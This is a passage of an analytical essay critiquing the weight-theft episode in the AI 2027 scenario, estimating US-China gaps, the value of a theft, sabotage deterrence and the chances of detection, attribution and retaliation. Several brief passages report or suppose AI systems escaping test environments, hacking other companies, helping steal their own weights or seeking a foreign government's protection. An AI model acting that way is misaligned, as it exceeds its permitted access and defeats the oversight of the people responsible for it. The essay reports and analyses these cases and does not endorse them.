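Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open model appeared in the next 29 days. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting from that day would make the gap at release 52 days. On another index, Kimi scored above all but one of the American models listed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

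The gap is larger on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, so public tests may overstate how capable open models are. These estimates also leave out unreleased models. If an American lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a Chinese model three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the internal one. That would bring the gap back to where AI 2027 puts it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the correction could be smaller.

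A small gap lowers the value of a theft because China will soon reach the same level anyway. A rough formula shows how much:

months gained = gap − months to copy the weights − months to get the model running

AI 2027 allows about a month for the last step. The table compares a copy made in hours with one that takes three months.

| Gap before the theft | Gain if copying takes hours | Gain if copying takes three months |
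|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | none |
| 3 months | 2 months | none |
| 2 months | 1 month | none |

The gap in this formula has to be between the stolen model and what China has in its own labs. If that gap is three months, a fast theft gains China two months and a slow one gains it nothing. The formula leaves out any further benefit, such as what Chinese engineers learn from the architecture. It also gives every month the same value, a bad assumption when research is accelerating.

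### Why China steals only one model

In the original AI 2027, China never gets the weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4. A reader on an online forum called it naive to think that a state with spies inside OpenBrain could steal weights only once or twice. The reader also asked whether China could instead distill the models from their answers.

One of the scenario's authors agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said that the choice to leave it out had been a toss-up. He remembered two main reasons for stopping at Agent-2. The first was that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. The second was that China was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so another stolen model would not have been worth the much greater effort.

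After the first theft, OpenBrain closes some connections, which limits uploads without hindering research much. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so stealing it the same way would take over three months. China could still try a much bigger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see the preparations.

By the formula above, the upload limit alone makes a second theft pointless for a country two or three months behind. The narrow gap is a weaker reason not to steal again, because a month contains far more progress by then. OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at 10 times the normal pace in June and 25 times in August. DeepCent reaches the June pace in August. Those two months contain nearly three years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace, which would be very valuable to China if it could copy the weights quickly. China's more dovish officials in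 the story seem to think so, since they suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically entering a data centre.

Another forum participant, who had commented on the scenario before publication, thought China would probably have stolen the full weights again. He had become less confident in upload limits because developers were moving towards smaller models and thieves might compress the weights further. Compression could cut a three-month transfer to days, but the thieves would first have to do it on OpenBrain's own heavily watched servers.

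He was more confident that China would benefit from the later models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A thief could teach an older model those skills by training it on a newer model's answers, and China already has Agent-2. This would be hard while OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 to itself, but in July 2027 the company releases a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. Chinese companies could then distill that version much as they distilled Claude in 2026. The security forecast doesn't account for this.

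The scenario could reasonably have included two thefts, since it has only three main models to steal before security becomes very good. The AI Futures Project's later story includes a second theft. The number of thefts affects the race more than it affects the first American response, because each successful theft closes the gap again and gives OpenBrain less reason to believe its lead will last.

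### Whether a theft forces the United States to race

If Raschka's estimate of three months is about right, American companies can argue even without a theft that a close rival makes pausing too risky, as OpenBrain does over Agent-4.

Even with China about three months behind, though, the leading companies have some room to slow down. According to a headline and summary printed alongside EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a new model, until at least January 2027, and has introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use newly trained frontier models. A delay of a few weeks is much shorter than the pause OpenBrain's safety team wants, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

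The case for slowing down has also grown without any theft. In summer 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports these incidents and an open letter that called for someone to control the pace of AI development. But if China had already stolen a dangerous model, the copy would keep running there after the United States shelved the original, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Both countries would still have reason to stop together, but the danger would be a weaker reason for either to stop alone.

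Better security could encourage racing. *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning brings only a short lead if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, and that protecting the weights makes the lead longer and therefore more valuable. The post presents this as a possibility and does not claim that security does more harm than good. If it is right, tighter security after a theft would push the United States to race even if nobody in Washington felt threatened by DeepCent.

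### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different way to hold a rival back. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if one state tried to reach superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, move on to open attacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to get far ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

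On this view, the American cyberattacks on DeepCent might be part of a stable balance. China would know that using Agent-2 to race ahead would bring more sabotage, and the United States would know the same about its own projects.

However, sabotage may not work well enough when it matters. Dean asked his ten participants how much better at hacking American AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months. They estimated about 23 times better, measured by the length of the hacking tasks that each side's AI can do. He projects an American advantage of only about 2.5 times in December 2026 and 4 times in August 2027, rising to 50 times in December 2027, ten months after the theft.

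Sabotage is most useful when it is secret, which makes it a poor deterrent. Dean expects both sides to begin covertly, because an undetected bug can slow a project for weeks or months. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a government that proves it can sabotage a rival's training run shows the rival where to look for the bug.

Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states may not be able to observe each other's progress well enough to know when to strike. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but training a dangerous model can look much like training an ordinary one. And if cyberattacks fail, the next step is to bomb sites in a country with nuclear weapons.

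The response to a theft could make Arnold's problem worse. Chinese spies tell Beijing how far OpenBrain has progressed, but by August the United States has caught the last of them. This protects OpenBrain's secrets but removes some of the information that deterrence depends on. A government that can no longer see its rival's progress may assume the worst and attack too early.

### Negotiation

In the AI 2027 scenario, American diplomats consider in August 2027 what an AI arms control treaty might look like. The White House prefers to extend the US lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats fail. China has the stronger interest in a deal because it is losing and new chip restrictions are likely to widen the gap.

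The theft makes China look like a country that would cheat on a treaty, and an American President who had just authorised cyberattacks would struggle to win support for one at home. But the theft also reduces what the United States would give up by stopping. A country with a two-month lead has less to lose from a freeze than one with a six-month lead, as long as it believes the other side will freeze too.

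That belief would have to rest on monitoring chips. Inspectors could never be sure that China had deleted a file that fits on a small drive, but large data centres are hard to hide. An agreement that limited how many chips each side could use would restrain DeepCent whether it had trained its model or stolen it. China might well refuse if the limits preserved the American advantage in computing power, which stealing weights wouldn't reduce.

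## Do authors overstate the clarity? Estimating the whole chain

In *AI 2027*, the United States detects the theft, concludes that China was responsible and retaliates, all in February 2027. Each step is believable by itself, but the chance that all three follow a theft is much lower than the chance of any one step. This is easy to miss when the story covers all three in a few paragraphs.

### A worked example

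Suppose China has just copied the weights of the leading American model. The probabilities below are guesses that illustrate how the steps combine, and someone else could reasonably choose values 20 percentage points higher or lower for any of them.

- The US government learns of the theft within a month: 0.6. Dean expects Washington to find out within that time, but stealthy intrusions have often gone unnoticed for longer.
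- Having learned of the theft, it soon concludes with high confidence that the Chinese state is responsible: 0.6. China is the obvious suspect, but firm evidence has often taken months.
- Having reached that conclusion, it retaliates beyond legal and economic measures, for instance with sabotage or a military threat: 0.3. Washington is not known to have done this over espionage alone, but a frontier model would matter more than personnel files.

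Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.108, or about 11%. If China had only an even chance of stealing the weights, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 5%.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two alone.

| Number changed | Low value | Retaliation | High value | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within a month (0.6) | 0.4 | 7% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Confident attribution (0.6) | 0.4 | 7% | 0.9 | 16% |
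| Decision to retaliate (0.3) | 0.1 | 4% | 0.7 | 25% |

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. The decision to retaliate still matters most, because it is the hardest to estimate and has the most room to rise. Retaliation would follow 30% of thefts if detection and attribution were both certain, and 36% if instead the President always retaliated once he was confident of the culprit. Retaliation would become more likely than not if all three numbers were about 0.8.

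The range for the President's decision is wide because a real President may be less predictable than the one in the scenario. Max Harms, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, assumes in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's President is Donald Trump. He calls Trump "wildly unpredictable" and thinks the President as written, who defers to his advisers, is too sane. If Harms is right, Trump might do nothing, or something far more drastic than sabotage.

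Tabletop exercises suggest a higher figure. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says the group has run its exercise over 30 times and that "there are always cyberattacks". It doesn't say who launches them or whether they are a response to a theft. The exercise starts in April 2027 with China already holding the weights. If all the players know this from the start, nobody has to notice the theft or work out who did it, so the exercises are weak evidence for the first two numbers.

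### Crude and quiet thefts

A crude theft is easier to notice and to trace, so the two steps are correlated. Suppose half of thefts are crude and half are quiet, and that Washington notices 90% of the crude ones within a month and confidently attributes 70% of those. For quiet thefts, suppose both figures are 30%.

Out of 100 thefts, Washington then notices 45 crude ones and 15 quiet ones. It attributes about 36 of those 60, again 60%, so the overall chance of retaliation is still 11%. The attribution figure already includes the correlation, because it covers only thefts that Washington has noticed. Averaging the attribution rates over all thefts would give 50%, and an overall chance of retaliation of 9%.

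The correlation does change the estimate for a particular kind of theft. Retaliation follows about 19% of crude thefts but only 3% of quiet ones. The theft in AI 2027 is fast and makes little attempt at stealth, so 19% is the better estimate for it. Officials in the story have also just seen what Agent-2 can do, which might justify raising the figure for the President's willingness to retaliate to 0.5. That would bring the chance of retaliation to about 32%.

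The scenario is therefore more plausible than the simple product suggests, but even these generous numbers leave the sequence at about one in three.

### Other responses need less certainty

Hardening requires only a suspicion that someone has taken the weights, and the United States might race harder without knowing of any theft. The table extends the example with more invented numbers.

| Response | What officials must believe | Calculation | Chance after a theft |
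|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | someone may have stolen the weights | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Racing harder | China has caught up or soon will | (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) | 42% |
| Retaliation | the Chinese state stole the weights | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 11% |

For hardening, 0.7 is the chance that the lab or the government at least suspects a theft within a month, and 0.8 is the chance that they then tighten security clearly earlier or further than they otherwise would have.

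The calculation for racing has two parts. In the first, Washington learns of the theft within a month (0.6) and speeds up because of it (0.5). In the second, it misses the theft (0.4), but intelligence agencies notice that Chinese AI has suddenly improved (0.5), and the United States speeds up in response (0.6). This last figure is slightly higher than the 0.5 for speeding up in the first part because a rival's working model is more alarming than news that the rival has stolen the weights.

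With these numbers, a theft is five times as likely to produce hardening as retaliation.

The table leaves out what would have happened without a theft. Harms doubts that China would have used up its spies to steal Agent-2 by February 2027, since he expects it to settle for stealing algorithmic improvements. He doesn't think this matters much to the story, because China might have started nationalising its AI companies by then, and American intelligence would notice and Washington would react in much the same way.

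If he is right, the theft explains less than it seems to. Suppose the United States had a 5% chance of sabotaging the leading Chinese AI project that year even without the theft. If the theft raised the chance to 11%, it would account for only about half of that 11%.

### Paths that a single story hides

The worked example can also show what happens after 100 successful thefts. The split between the last two groups is a pure guess, because nobody knows how many thefts go unnoticed.

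- In 11 cases, Washington confidently blames China and retaliates with sabotage or worse.
- In 25, it confidently blames China but goes no further than legal and economic measures.
- In 24, it knows about the theft but isn't sure who did it.
- In 20, it finds out after more than a month.
- In 20, it never finds out.

If nobody notices a theft, the security weakness stays in place and China could use it again to steal later models, whereas in AI 2027 Beijing expects to get only one chance. American officials would see DeepCent keeping pace and might conclude that its engineers were better than they had thought.

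If the theft is discovered late, China will already have had most of the benefit, and a president would find it harder to justify an attack meant to slow China down. Investigators would focus on how the thieves got in.

Disagreement over the culprit causes a different kind of delay. One agency might suspect China and another Russia, while the lab's investigators suspect an employee who wanted to sell the file. The government could still tighten the lab's security that week. It could also retaliate against China on weak evidence, a possibility the 11% estimate leaves out. If it did so in a tenth of the disputed cases and a twentieth of the late ones, the total would rise to about 14%.

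The White House and the company might also agree to keep the theft secret, to protect an informant or a trade negotiation. The other American labs would then not learn how the thieves got in and could lose their own weights the same way. Outsiders could not tell a theft kept secret from one that nobody had noticed.

Officials might direct their anger at the lab. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models, apparently in part because of a suspicion about one of the company's customers. A company that had just lost its weights could expect lawsuits, hearings and perhaps a forced change of management. Its rivals would learn that reporting a theft is dangerous, and the White House might take longer to hear about the next one.

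A false alarm can set off the same response as a real theft by China. An engineer's unannounced backup could look like a theft, and so could a Chinese model's improvement through legitimate research. If there is a 20% chance of a real theft in a given year, and a 60% chance that Washington notices it within a month, real thefts produce an alarm in 12% of years. If a mistake convincing enough to reach the President happens in another 5% of years, nearly three in ten of the alarms he hears are false.

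Weights could also leave a lab without any state's involvement. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that the agents had taken OpenAI weights. In AI 2027, nobody asks in February whether Agent-2 might have helped in the theft of its own weights. US officials consider something similar only in August, when a small group plans for an AI that escapes and seeks a foreign government's protection.

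### The case for telling one story

A story has to pick one path, and the likeliest path can leave out a lot that will probably happen. In a reply to critics of *AI 2027* a few weeks after its release, the team gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of them belongs in a story made up of likely events, but at least one will probably occur. (If they are independent, the chance is 66%.)

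This is a good reason to leave out unlikely shocks, but the same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the steps that stay in. In the worked example, detection and attribution each have a 60% chance, so a writer who always picks the likelier option would include both, although they happen together only 36% of the time. Harms similarly thinks that building a whole scenario by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go smoothly because each part of it should. He calls the result "unrealistically smooth", though still likelier than any other particular story.

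With these numbers, retaliation isn't the more likely option even on its own. The most common outcome, occurring only a quarter of the time, is that Washington blames China and goes no further than sanctions. Kokotajlo and colleagues may well think that a president would probably order sabotage, but the main text gives no probability for it. Their story's two endings also left room for a second path, but both share the same theft and response.

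The team's better argument is that details expose assumptions. Its concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. The team also invited bets and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast.

*AI 2027* gives the size of the stolen file, the number of servers and the speed of the connections, so readers can check whether the copying would fit into two hours. But it describes the attribution of the theft only as "unmistakable", which gives readers nothing to check. The scenario is most detailed about the engineering and least detailed about what officials know, even though whether retaliation makes sense depends on what they know.

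The bets have a similar gap. A few weeks after release, the team had confirmed two, one on when AI would reach the scenario's milestone for superhuman coding and one on the scenario's overall accuracy. The team had asked for conditional bets of the form "if there is an intelligence explosion, X will happen". A bet on whether Washington would blame China within a month of a theft would fit that form.

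Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that they are "not particularly attached" to their scenario and that it shows one of many possible futures. There is no reason to doubt this, since their exercises end very differently, sometimes with governments "asleep at the wheel". However, they also write on their website that "Our goal is predictive accuracy", so the episode can't be only an illustration. Their warnings about uncertainty mostly concern how fast AI will improve, which the team thought could be up to about five times slower or faster. The warnings don't cover how likely Washington is to identify the thief.

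AI 2027's predictive success makes it harder to treat its story as just one possibility. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), co-author Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the team's next project, credits AI 2027 with having predicted the quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026 "plus something like the fight over Fable". If "something like" is close enough to count as a correct prediction, almost any Chinese theft followed by almost any American response would count as another. The next project, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, avoids this ambiguity by describing itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

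The last defence is that the AI Futures Project later wrote about a theft that nobody notices, which shows that it takes the possibility seriously. But that theft goes unnoticed only because Agent-4 helps the thieves. Human hackers don't steal the weights unnoticed through their own skill in either of the group's two stories, though that is how espionage usually goes unnoticed in reality.

### How readers took the episode

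AI 2027 has had far more readers than most forecasts. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, say millions have read it. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about it for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

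A critic on an online forum took this as evidence that people read the scenario as a warning about China rather than about unsafe AI. Another commenter replied that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, and that Vance had at least not dismissed a pause. The reply seems fairer to Vance, because his answer doesn't show where his worry about China came from. But the critic has a point about the story, since China's theft is its most dramatic event of early 2027.

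Nathan Labenz goes further and says that AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition" the race, meaning they help bring it about by making people believe in it, according to the show notes for *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a September 2026 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The AI 2027 team has rejected any such aim and hopes its story won't come true. The story could still have that effect, because an official who remembers the plot may expect a theft to be obvious and cyberattacks to be the normal response. There is no evidence so far that any official has acted on it.

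Many Chinese readers never heard about the theft. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes nine items from the first few days after AI 2027 was published. One article, on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline that jumped from late 2026 to March 2027 and left out everything about China. The blogger Liu Wei included the stolen weights but called China "East Big". Another post included the theft and labelled the whole scenario science fiction. It had 24 views two weeks later.

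A larger study, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), found that 60% of Chinese sources on AI 2027 mentioned US-China competition, usually in passing. According to the study, the omissions are most likely due to self-censorship, along with readers caring more about technology than geopolitics.

Readers who went to the original often disliked it. In a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu with over 155,000 views, many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist, and some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. More doubt about the attribution would not have satisfied them, since China would still be the thief in the story, but it would have made the episode read less like an accusation.

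### What a careful author would state

A few more sentences would make the episode much easier to judge. The February passage might run as follows, with invented details:

OpenBrain's security team discovers the transfer at six in the morning. That afternoon, it tells the White House that someone has taken about 3 terabytes of data, probably Agent-2's weights. Two days later, the FBI knows whose account the thieves used, but not whether its owner helped them. After three weeks, the intelligence agencies think there is an 85% chance that China is responsible, mainly because of its motive and past thefts. They assign most of the remaining 15% to Russia. The President, who sent counterintelligence officers to the lab on the first day, now approves a cyberattack on DeepCent, using a plan the Pentagon drew up in December because Chinese AI was catching up.

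This version specifies who knows about the theft, when they learn of it and how sure they are. A reader who thinks three weeks is too fast, or 85% too high, can work out what would change. The version also separates the hardening from the cyberattack, since only the cyberattack had to wait until a culprit was identified. A footnote could add how likely the author thinks each step is, and what would probably have followed if it hadn't happened.

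The December plan gives the President a reason to attack DeepCent that has nothing to do with the theft. An author who includes such a plan should say whether the President would have used it without the theft, and roughly when. The theft triggered the attack if he would otherwise have waited until August, but mostly gave him a justification if he was going to approve it in March anyway.
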